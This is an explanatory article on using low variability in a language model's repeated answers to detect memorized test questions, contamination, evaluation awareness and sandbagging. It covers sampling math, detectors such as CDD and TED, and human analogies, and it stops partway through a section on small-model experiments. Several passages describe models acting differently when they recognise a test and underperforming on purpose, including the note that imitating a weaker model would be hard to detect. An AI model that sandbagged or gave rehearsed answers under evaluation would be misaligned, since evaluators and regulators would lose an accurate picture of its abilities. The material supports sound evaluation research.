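# Low answer variability as evidence of memorized or rehearsed behavior in language models

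## What answer variability is and how it is measured

Answer variability is how much a language model's answers differ when it is asked the same thing more than once. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually pick their words partly at random, so some variation is normal. Researchers who test models have become interested in answers that vary much less than expected. Unusually uniform answers might mean that the model memorized the answer during training, that it is following a rehearsed pattern because it has recognized a test, that it is underperforming on purpose, or only that the question was easy.

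Suppose an evaluator asks a model fifty times, "If 3 pens cost 2 dollars, what do 12 pens cost?" In a varied set of answers, 35 might give the correct total of 8 dollars, ten might give 6, and five might give 24. Among the 35 correct answers, some would show the arithmetic and others would only state the total. In an unvaried set, 49 answers might read "The pens cost 8 dollars", word for word, and one might read "They cost 8 dollars". Low variability does not imply correctness, since fifty copies of "The pens cost 6 dollars" would vary even less.

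### How a model picks its words

A language model generates text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how this works. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Each token becomes part of the context for all later ones, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

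Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters each draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between scores and a high one shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for a toy customer-service program with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

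| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every row, but halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's share from about 64% to 87%. A model's answers can therefore look more uniform just because the temperature was lower. Two other common settings have a similar effect. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Comparing two models' variability means little unless the evaluator used the same settings for both.

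At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the most probable token every time instead, which produces the greedy output. Fifty greedy runs should give the same answer regardless of what the model saw in training, so their agreement carries no information about the model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. The output is the same whether the chosen token had a 51% probability or a 99% probability. Any test that relies on resampling, or giving a model the same prompt many times, therefore has to run at a temperature above zero.

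In practice, answers still vary a little at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 greedy answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from an open Qwen model included 80 distinct texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers differed because servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched.

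Such rounding changes the chosen token only where two tokens nearly tie. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and trailed it by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same flips in current systems. Differences between greedy runs thus depend partly on how busy the server was, so they are a poor substitute for resampling.

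### Three kinds of variability

The fifty pen answers illustrate variability across samples, where the prompt stays the same and only the random draws change. Variability across wordings is how much the answers change when the evaluator rephrases the question without changing its meaning or correct answer, for instance by asking, "Pens are 3 for 2 dollars. How much is a dozen?" Variability across test items is how much the answers or scores differ from one question to the next within a whole test. Messing's statistical model of evaluation error has a separate term for each.

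A model's answers can vary greatly between wordings of a question even when they never vary across repeated samples of one wording. For example, a model might answer "8 dollars" fifty times out of fifty to one wording and "6 dollars" fifty times out of fifty to another. An evaluator who only resampled one wording would miss this variability. For research that uses models to label documents, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, separate reliability across prompts from reliability across repeated samples of one prompt, and set a separate sampling budget for each.

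Measuring variability across rewordings requires a rule for what counts as the same question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if it doesn't alter the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. On a multiple-choice test, one simple way to measure the effect of rewording is to count the distinct answers a model gives across all versions of a question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses the original question plus five paraphrases, so with four options the count for each question ranges from one to four.

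Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance in correctness into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from the wordings. For example, suppose a model answers two questions, each in four wordings, and every answer is scored 1 or 0. The model gets the first question right in all four wordings and the second in two. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, and the variance of the eight scores is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The item part is the variance of the two questions' average scores, 1 and 0.5, which is 0.0625. The wording part is the average of the variances within each question, 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125, or two thirds of the total.

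If an evaluator samples only one answer per wording, some of the differences between answers may come from random sampling rather than the rewording. Romanou and colleagues used a single run, so they treat their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Separating the two effects requires several samples of each wording.

Most benchmark research analyzes scores across items. For example, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, use statistical models to estimate how difficult each item is. Researchers searching for odd behavior may instead examine the answers themselves. If a model picks option B on 80 of 100 questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, its answers vary suspiciously little across items. Response-position entropy measures how much the chosen positions vary.

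### Four measures on ten answers

Suppose the evaluator draws ten answers to the pen question, and the greedy output is "The pens cost 8 dollars". For simplicity, let every word or number be one token.

| Sampled answer | Times drawn | Edit distance from greedy output |
|---|---|---|
| The pens cost 8 dollars | 4 | 0 |
| They cost 8 dollars | 2 | 2 |
| The total is 8 dollars | 1 | 2 |
| The pens cost 6 dollars | 2 | 1 |
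| The pens cost 24 dollars | 1 | 1 |

The exact-match rate is the share of samples identical to the greedy output, here 4 in 10. An evaluator can also compare the samples with one another. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and eight of those pairs, or 18%, match exactly (six among the four copies of the first answer, and one for each of the two answers drawn twice). The two versions give quite different rates for the same data, so it matters which one a study uses.

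Token edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns one text into another. Turning "The pens cost 8 dollars" into "They cost 8 dollars" takes two edits, replacing "The" with "They" and deleting "pens". The ten samples differ from the greedy output by 0.9 tokens on average. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use edit distance to compute peakedness, the share of samples that nearly match the greedy output. Longer answers have more room to differ, so they scale the cut-off for a near match to answer length.

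Edit distance doesn't measure meaning. The wrong answer "The pens cost 6 dollars" is one edit away from the right answer, closer than "The total is 8 dollars", which is correct but two edits away. Counting meaning clusters avoids this problem. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, with a second language model judging whether they do. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. By this rule, the ten pen answers form three clusters, with seven answers at 8 dollars, two at 6 and one at 24.

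Entropy measures how spread out the answers are over those clusters. If p_c is the share of answers in cluster c, then

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same, and 1.10 if the three clusters were equally large. Treating every distinct text as its own category gives 1.47, because differences in phrasing then count too. Farquhar and colleagues built their measure to catch answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so they treated high entropy as the warning sign. Researchers looking for memorized or rehearsed answers look for low values of the same measure.

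The grouping method can change the result a lot. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) mainly compares pairs of adjacent characters, and merges two answers if they share at least 40% of all the distinct pairs found in either. "The pens cost 8 dollars" and "The pens cost 6 dollars" share 20 of 24 such pairs, counting spaces. Every other answer in the table also meets the 40% threshold when compared with the greedy output, so this rule puts all ten in one cluster and the entropy drops from 0.80 to zero. A simple text comparison can work reasonably well on long answers but still miss a one-character difference that changes the meaning of a short one.

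The number of samples also matters. Ten identical answers are not conclusive, because a model that gives its usual answer only 75% of the time will still give it ten times in a row about once in 18 attempts. It would give that answer fifty times in a row less than once in a million attempts.

### What an evaluator hopes to detect

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Dong and colleagues include translations, added explanations and alternative solutions among the variants, which can be hard to spot. Contamination inflates scores because a model trained on the answers may do well on the test without improving on similar problems. For this reason, a testing program that NIST announced in July 2026 keeps its datasets away from developers, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, an article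 on the trade news site PYMNTS.

Memorization is narrower than contamination and means that the model has stored a training example well enough to reproduce it. A test question that appeared once among trillions of training tokens contaminates the test, but the model may be unable to recite any of it. Finding no sign of memorization therefore doesn't show that the test is uncontaminated.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition need not change the model's answers. It becomes a problem, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains, when the model conditions its reasoning or responses on cues that it is being evaluated. One form this could take is scripted behavior, in which the model gives a fixed, well-rehearsed response to anything that looks like a safety test. Its good behavior on such tests would then be weak evidence of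 how it behaves with ordinary users.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, so it lowers scores, whereas contamination raises them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that if models sandbag, rules based on capability tests could systematically underestimate what they can do. A developer or regulator might clear a model for release because it failed a test it could have passed.

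### How to read a detector's results

A detector turns a measure of variability into a score for each question, and an evaluator then decides how high the score must be to flag the question. Suppose a detector scores questions by how alike their sampled answers are. Four contaminated questions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated question scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Here, there are 20 possible pairs of a contaminated and a clean question, and the contaminated question scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean questions higher than contaminated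 ones.

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible cut-offs, but an evaluator has to pick one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four contaminated questions and one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 reduces the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then flags only two of the four contaminated questions.

If contamination is rare, even a detector with a modest false-positive rate can flag more clean questions than contaminated ones. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, 20 of them contaminated. A detector that catches 75% of the contaminated questions and has a false-positive rate of 20% would correctly flag 15 questions and wrongly flag 196, so about 93% of its flags would be false alarms.

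## Why memorized or rehearsed answers might vary less

The idea that results can be suspiciously uniform is much older than language models. Statisticians have applied it to experimental data, and psychologists to people who may be lying. Both first had to work out how much variation to expect when nothing was wrong.

### Mendel's peas

Between 1856 and 1863, the monk Gregor Mendel bred about 29,000 pea plants and counted how often traits such as wrinkled seeds appeared. His theory of inheritance predicted simple ratios, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936) that Mendel's counts fit these ratios too well.

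Fisher used the chi-square statistic, which is the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the expected count. Mendel reported 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, while an exact 3:1 ratio would give 5,493 and 1,831. Both counts are off by 19, so chi-square is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or about 0.26. If the theory is right and the counts differ from it only by chance, the average chi-square equals the number of counts that are free to vary, called the degrees of freedom. Here that number is one, because the first count and the total determine the second.

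A low chi-squared value in one experiment means little. Mendel's largest test, which followed three traits at once, gave 15.3 on 26 degrees of freedom, and Fisher thought a fit that close might occur once in twenty genuine trials. The total over all the experiments was 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, and Fisher calculated that only about 7 in 100,000 honest repetitions of the whole program would fit better. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the program a million times and found about 2 in 100,000.

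Fisher also found that some of Mendel's counts agreed with a slightly wrong prediction. To find out whether a plant was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and checked whether any lacked the dominant trait. About 5.6% of hybrids (0.75 to the tenth power) would have no such offspring by chance and be counted as purebred, so a test of 600 plants should have identified about 377.5 hybrids. Mendel overlooked this, expected 400 and reported 399. Similarly, reproducing a mistake in a test's answer key is better evidence that a language model has memorized the answer than getting it right.

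The close fit had more than one possible cause. Fisher suspected that an assistant who knew the expected results had deceived Mendel. Pires and Branco show that unconscious bias could account for the numbers without fraud. Fisher could calculate his baseline from probability theory, which specifies how much counts of independent plants should vary, but no comparable theory exists for a language model's answers.

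### Liars who repeat themselves

The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall proposed a "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis, in which liars try to repeat a prepared story, while truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time and so drop some details and add others. Truthful accounts might then vary as much as false ones, or more. Many people instead expect liars to contradict themselves. *The devil is in the detail*, by Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, cites a survey in which 82% of police officers believed that a truthful person's successive statements are more consistent than a liar's.

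Hudson and colleagues tested this on 160 people. Some watched a nature documentary, while others took a USB stick and then used a written summary to pretend they had watched the documentary. Everyone described the film twice. Liars and truth-tellers repeated and omitted similar numbers of details, but truth-tellers added more new ones, so the liars' accounts were slightly more consistent overall. The difference seems to be small in general. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of meta-analyses covering 52 studies, found that liars were as consistent between statements as truth-tellers. The estimated gap was a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the data were almost ten times as likely if there was no gap as if there was one.

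Liars who plan a story together may agree with each other more closely than truthful partners do. Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson questioned ten lying pairs and ten truthful pairs about an alibi, and the lying partners' accounts matched better. The meta-analyses, however, found no clear difference between lying and truthful pairs in this respect.

A prepared story helps only with questions that the liar anticipated. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers with 24 guilty and 24 innocent participants. The interviewers demanded quick answers, asked about minor details such as the number of chairs in a room, and unexpectedly repeated the interview a week later. This time the liars were less consistent, and a statistical model using consistency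 alone classified 69% of participants correctly. That measure counted a repeated "I don't remember" as consistent. When the researchers instead treated repeated evasions as a sign of deception, accuracy rose to 94%.

The baseline in these studies is how much honest people's accounts normally vary, which researchers can find only by interviewing honest people in the same way. This variation depends on the delay, the questions and whether people know that a second interview is coming.

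### The argument from repeated text

When an evaluator resamples a language model, each answer starts from the same prompt, and the model has no access to its earlier answers. Unlike a human liar, it can't stay consistent by remembering what it said last time, so any agreement between the samples has to come from the token probabilities.

Training on a text raises the probability of each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. If training raises them far enough, the model will usually reproduce the text even with random sampling switched on. Dong and colleagues argue that such repetition would be very unlikely otherwise. Suppose that a model's output tokens have an average probability of 0.95. The chance that a particular 100-token text recurs in a second sample is then

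0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. They conclude that if a model keeps producing identical or very similar texts, the most likely cause is memorization. In their example, exact matches made up 0.35% of comparisons for a clean model, and more than 20 times as many after the model had trained on the leaked data once.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure of 0.95 and to the length of the answer:

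| Probability of each token | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If each token has a probability of 0.99, a model will produce the same 100-token text about 37% of the time, so fifty samples would contain about 18 copies. But a model could also average 0.99 per token on a question it has never seen. A routine calculation in a standard format, for example, might leave few real choices about what to write next.

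Ordinary training can also narrow a model's choices and make it more repetitive, even without contamination. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. The factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. A factor of 1.2 allows about 83 million plausible 100-token answers, while a factor of 1.01 allows fewer than three. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), which describes the same research, compares base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with their aligned versions, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. The aligned models concentrate probability sharply from the start of an answer, and writing out reasoning step by step extends the effect to later tokens.

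The effect of sampling settings compounds over a long answer. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) applies these settings to each token's probability before combining the probabilities for a whole text. Suppose that at every step a model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative 0.05. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raises the likelier token's probability to about 0.975, and a 100-token text made up only of the likelier tokens then appears in 8% of samples instead of 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.5, it appears in 76%.

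Low variability in short answers is very weak evidence of memorization. If asked for the capital of France, a model that has learned the fact and a model that memorized the test question will both output "Paris" nearly every time. If the first does so 95% of the time and the second 99%, a repeated "Paris" is only 1.04 times as likely under memorization. If those are instead the probabilities of repeating each token in a 100-token answer, an exact repetition of the whole answer is about 62 times as likely under memorization. Resampling is therefore more informative for written solutions than for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer may be one letter.

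### Why the average token probability can mislead

Multiplying token probabilities doesn't require the tokens to be independent. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. These conditional probabilities already account for dependence between tokens, such as "York" being much more likely after "New" than elsewhere.

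Averaging entropy across all tokens can mislead because the randomness in real answers is concentrated in a few places. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) finds that most tokens in a model's written reasoning have low entropy, and calls the uncertain minority "forking tokens" because they can send the reasoning in different directions. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to total entropy.

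Three imaginary models show how much this matters. All three write 100-token answers with an average token probability of about 0.95:

- The first model faces the same odds at every token. Two of its answers match with a probability of about 0.006, as in the original calculation.
- The second is certain of 90 tokens and chooses evenly between two options at each of the other ten. Two answers match only if all ten choices agree, which has a probability of about 0.001.
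- The third makes one even choice at the first token. One branch leads to a fixed text, and the other to free writing with an average token probability of 0.91. Both answers take the fixed branch a quarter of the time, so they match with a probability of about 0.25.

The average is the same, but the chance of a match differs by a factor of about 250. To calculate that chance properly, an evaluator needs the model's probabilities at each step. With only the text, the evaluator has to estimate it from samples.

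Counting only exact matches can also hide memorization. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in its training data. The model had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact text, and a 35.8% chance of producing either the exact text or one of two slightly altered versions. The greedy output was one of the altered versions, so a strict comparison with the book would have missed the memorization at temperature zero. This is a good reason to use edit distance with some tolerance, as peakedness does.

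The argument is strongest when the repeated text is long, distinctive and known to the evaluator. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. For about 62,000 passages from one novel, they measured the chance that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens word for word. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. They count a passage as memorized if that chance is at least 1 in 1,000, so false alarms on such prose should be very rare.

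However, test answers are usually less distinctive than novels. A resampling test also compares the model's answers with one another, often without access to the training data. A model could give the same 100-token explanation fifty times because it strongly favors one phrasing, even if that phrasing appears in no training document. The repetition would show that the model's output is concentrated, but not that it copied the explanation.

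### Partial memorization can increase variability

A model might sometimes recite an answer and sometimes compose it freely, rather than always doing one or the other. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a contamination detector on this possibility. It studies models trained on reworded test questions, with changed names, settings, numbers or sentence structure. It proposes that such a model alternates between "memory adherence", in which it follows a stored template, and "perturbation drift", in which random sampling shapes the answer.

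Liang and colleagues' detector scores each answer using its least probable tokens. It adds up those tokens' log probabilities and divides by the answer's length, so a score closer to zero means that even the least probable tokens were fairly likely. They then measure how much this score varies across samples.

Let p be the share of answers that the model recalls. Recalled answers have a mean score of m1 and a standard deviation of s1, and freely generated answers have a mean of m2 and a standard deviation of s2. The overall mean is

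m = p·m1 + (1−p)·m2

The variance is the average squared distance from m. Within each group, that distance has two sources, the spread around the group's own mean and the gap between that mean and m:

Variance = p·[s1² + (m1−m)²] + (1−p)·[s2² + (m2−m)²]

Substituting for m gives m1−m = (1−p)(m1−m2) and m2−m = −p(m1−m2). The two gap terms then add up to p(1−p)(m1−m2)², so

Variance = p·s1² + (1−p)·s2² + p(1−p)·(m1−m2)²

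The last term is zero when the model always recalls or never does, and largest when it does each half the time. For example, suppose recalled answers have a mean score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while free answers have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Share of answers recalled (p) | Variance of the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 |
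| 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.0025 |

A model that recalls the answer half the time has almost ten times the variance of a clean model. Variance falls below the clean level only when the model recalls more than about 98% of its answers, so an evaluator who looked only for low variance would miss recall at any lower rate.

These figures depend on a large gap between the two means. If recalled and free answers had the same mean score, the last term would vanish and variance would fall steadily as recall increased. The figures also depend on the clean model writing in a single mode. If it switched between a short solution and a long one, its scores could also form two groups, producing high variance without any recall.

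Partial memorization can also move different measures of variability in opposite directions, raising the variance of the score while making the text more repetitive. Suppose that recalled answers are always identical and freely generated answers never match another answer. If the model recalls its answer half the time (p = 0.5), a quarter of all pairs of samples match exactly, compared with none for the clean model.

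Memorization can also make a model's text more varied. If a clean model always solves the pen question and answers "8 dollars", its entropy is zero. If another copy was trained on a faulty answer key that lists 6 dollars, and it recalls the key half the time and solves the question the other half, its answers split into two equal meaning clusters and the entropy rises to 0.69.

### What each explanation predicts

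Uniform answers can have several causes, including memorization and sound knowledge. These causes should produce the same result when an evaluator resamples a question, but different results when the evaluator rewords it or compares answers across a whole test. A model that memorized the exact question may fail to recall the answer after a rewording, while a model with sound knowledge should still give the same answer, though its phrasing may vary.

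Training that strongly rewards one kind of response could make that response much more likely, as memorization does. A rehearsed response should depend on whatever makes the prompt look like a test, so it should stay the same under rewordings that keep that cue and change abruptly when the cue is removed. It may also appear on many different questions, unlike an answer memorized for one question.

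Sandbagging has no single pattern, because a model can fail on purpose in several ways. One simple way is to always choose option B, which would look very uniform across test items. Imitating a weaker model would be harder to notice, since a good imitation would copy the weaker model's variability along with its mistakes. A model that doesn't know the answer may also vary, guessing differently each time, or it may give the same wrong answer consistently.

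Sela (2026) found in *No Memorization, No Detection* that small models still gave varied answers when they had trained on test questions without memorizing them. The rows on memory below therefore apply only where a model has stored something it can recall. Every entry is a prediction that still needs testing.

| Explanation | Predicted variability across samples | Predicted variability across wordings | Predicted pattern across test items |
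|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory | Low, even in exact phrasing | High if recall fails after rewording | Answers follow the key; scores drop sharply on new items |
| Memory of reworded variants | High if recall is partial; low if nearly complete | Low for wordings close to the stored ones | Answers follow the key; scores are higher on items with stored variants |
| Sound knowledge | Low in meaning; phrasing may vary | Low in meaning | Answers follow the key; scores fall gradually as items get harder |
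| Script | Low, often including phrasing | Low until the cue disappears, then an abrupt change | Similar responses to different questions |
| Sandbagging by a fixed default | Low | Low | Very little variation, such as the same option on most items |
| Sandbagging by imitating a weaker model | Similar to the weaker model's | Similar to the weaker model's | Answers spread normally; errors resemble the weaker model's |
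| Ignorance | High if the model guesses evenly; low if it has a favorite guess | High if small changes sway the guess | Scores near chance; answers may favor one position |

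## Experiments that plant test questions in training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, so an evaluator usually can't check whether a detector was right about a released model. Researchers get around this by contaminating models themselves. They fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a relatively small dataset) on some of the questions from a test, then check whether the detector can tell those questions from others.

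### How CDD works

Dong and colleagues used such experiments to develop CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution), which looks for unusually low variability across samples. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection, and CDD was the only method they listed that relies on how much sampled answers vary. An evaluator applies it to each test question as follows:

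1. Put the question to the model once at temperature zero to get the greedy output.
2. Put it to the model 50 more times at a temperature of 0.8.
3. Count the token edits that separate each sample from the greedy output, using at most 100 tokens of each answer.
4. Count a sample as a near-copy if the number of edits is at most 5% of the length of the longest sample. For 100-token answers, the limit is five edits.
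5. Divide the number of near-copies by 50 to get the peakedness, and flag the question if the result is above 0.01.

The threshold in the last step is so low that a single near-copy among 50 samples, which gives a peakedness of 0.02, is enough to flag the question. If a clean model has a 1% chance of producing a near-copy in each sample, CDD will flag about 40% of questions (1 − 0.99^50). If the chance is 0.1%, CDD will still flag about 5%. These settings therefore suit only models and tasks where a clean model almost never produces near-copies.

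Fu and colleagues warn that CDD may give false positives on multiple-choice tests, where a model has few ways to answer. The length rule can make this worse. If the greedy output and 49 of the 50 samples are single letters, but the other sample is 100 tokens long, the limit is five edits for every sample. "A" then counts as a near-copy of "D", and the peakedness is 0.98.

On longer answers, CDD's limit can be too strict, so it can miss copies that a human reader would recognize at once. Dong and colleagues give the example of a coding problem about summing certain numbers in a list. Without contamination, CodeLlama 7B writes long programs that have little in common. After the model had trained twice on a solution written as a short loop, five of the ten answers they print matched that loop exactly. When the leaked solution was a single line of code, none of the ten matched it exactly, but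 most had the same structure with a different variable name. Versions of that line with different variable names are three edits apart, while the limit for 30-token answers is one edit.

### Results on models with about 7 billion parameters

Dong and colleagues contaminated four models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained CodeLlama and CodeGen on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and Llama 2 and Bloom on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. To save computing power, they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller number of added ones. They trained the models on the leaked problems up to 20 times, either alone or mixed with other data. In some runs, they paired each leaked problem with a correct solution that differed from the benchmark's own.

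The researchers then assembled 2,224 detection tasks, half of them contaminated and half clean. In each one, the detector had to decide whether a particular model had trained on a particular question.

They compared CDD with several other detectors, including two that use token probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to the model. If the text has N tokens with probabilities p_i, then

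perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i)

Training on a text lowers its perplexity. Min-k% averages the log probabilities of a text's least probable tokens, such as the bottom 20%, because even the most unusual words should be fairly probable if the model has trained on the text.

For example, suppose a model gives four tokens of a five-token text a probability of 0.5 each and the last one 0.05. The perplexity is 3.2, and the Min-20% score is the log of 0.05, or −3.0. If training raises the four probabilities to 0.6 and the last one to 0.2, perplexity falls to 2.1 and the Min-20% score rises to −1.6. Both measures change even though the model is still far from reciting the text.

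| Detector | AUROC, code | AUROC, math |
|---|---|---|
| CDD | 0.761 | 0.846 |
| Perplexity | 0.491 | 0.699 |
| Min-k% | 0.565 | 0.698 |

CDD did best on both. It also still worked when the leaked solution differed from the benchmark's, because it compares the samples with the model's own greedy output and doesn't use the benchmark's answer.

However, the clean cases came from models that had not been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning on code makes a model's programs more uniform, CDD would score well partly because it distinguishes fine-tuned models from untouched ones. A stricter experiment compares leaked and unleaked questions within the same fine-tuned model. Pooling several models may also have put perplexity at a disadvantage, since a clean question can have a lower perplexity in one model than a leaked question has in another.

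### Correcting a contaminated score

Dong and colleagues also proposed TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution) to estimate how well a contaminated model would have done without the leak. It discards every sample within two edits of the greedy output, removes duplicates among the rest, and grades what remains. They assume that the samples near the greedy output came from memory and that the others reflect the model's real ability.

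In one series of runs, a model that had not seen the leaked data solved 21.9% of problems, and TED lowered this to 20.9%. After 20 exposures to the leaked data, the raw score was 93.0%, and TED reduced it to 30.8%. Most of that reduction came from discarding answers close to the greedy output, since removing duplicates alone would have left the score at 83.1%.

TED cannot distinguish a memorized answer from one that is stable because the model knows how to solve the problem. All ten pen answers in the earlier table are within two edits of the greedy output, so TED would discard them all, including the seven correct ones, and leave nothing to grade. The effect is less extreme with longer answers but can still be large. Suppose a model answers a problem 50 times. Forty of the answers give the same correct solution in the same words, and the other ten all differ from it and from one another.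 If only two of those ten are correct, the model's ordinary score is 84%, but its TED score is 20%. The TED score would then measure how well the model does when it departs from its usual solution, which may be when it makes mistakes.

How often this happens depends on the model. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, tested TED on Llama 3.1 8B by training it on GSM8K for 20 passes. They divided the passes into mild, moderate and heavy contamination:

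| Accuracy on GSM8K | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.9% | 77.2% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| After TED | 70.4% | 72.3% | 30.6% | 5.0% |

TED lowered the clean model's score by only 1.5 points, although the model was right most of the time. Its correct answers evidently varied enough in wording for TED to keep many of them. This is reassuring, especially as Hou and colleagues had raised the discard limit from two edits to 50 to suit math solutions. But TED gave the heavily contaminated model a score of 5%, far below the 72% it had achieved before the leak, because its correct answers had become so uniform that TED removed nearly all of them. Heavy training on the test may have damaged some of the model's ability, but the corrected score is clearly a poor estimate of what the original model could do.

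Hou and colleagues propose a different correction, which steers the model away from its usual answer. Their software blocks the most probable token at the first few positions of an answer and then decodes the rest greedily. It blocks more positions when the entropy of the original answer is low. The heavily contaminated Llama model scored 48.8% under this method, fairly close to the clean model's 55.5% with greedy output. However, the method still relies on low entropy as a sign of memorization, and it lowered the clean model's score by eight points.

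A developer could also measure the effect of contamination directly. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers plant some test items in the training data and use them to calibrate a predictor of memorization. Its simulations use pairs of models from *Hubble* (2025), in which one model trained on planted test items and the other did not. The uncontaminated model's score is the target for the correction. An outside evaluator can't use this approach on a finished model.

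### Contamination without output collapse

Sela made the stricter comparison, between leaked and unleaked questions in the same fine-tuned model. The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, Sela fine-tuned each model on 300 ordinary training examples plus 100 leaked ones, then tested whether CDD could distinguish the leaked examples from 100 unleaked ones. The leaked set appeared in the training data zero, one, five or ten times.

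Sela also varied the number of trained parameters. Some runs used LoRA at rank 8, where the number of trained parameters equals 0.1% to 0.2% of the model's total. Others used LoRA at rank 256, where it equals about 4% to 6%, or full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's parameters. Including tests on HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition math problems, there were 144 conditions. For each one, Sela chose the CDD threshold that best separated the two groups, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain CDD's failures.

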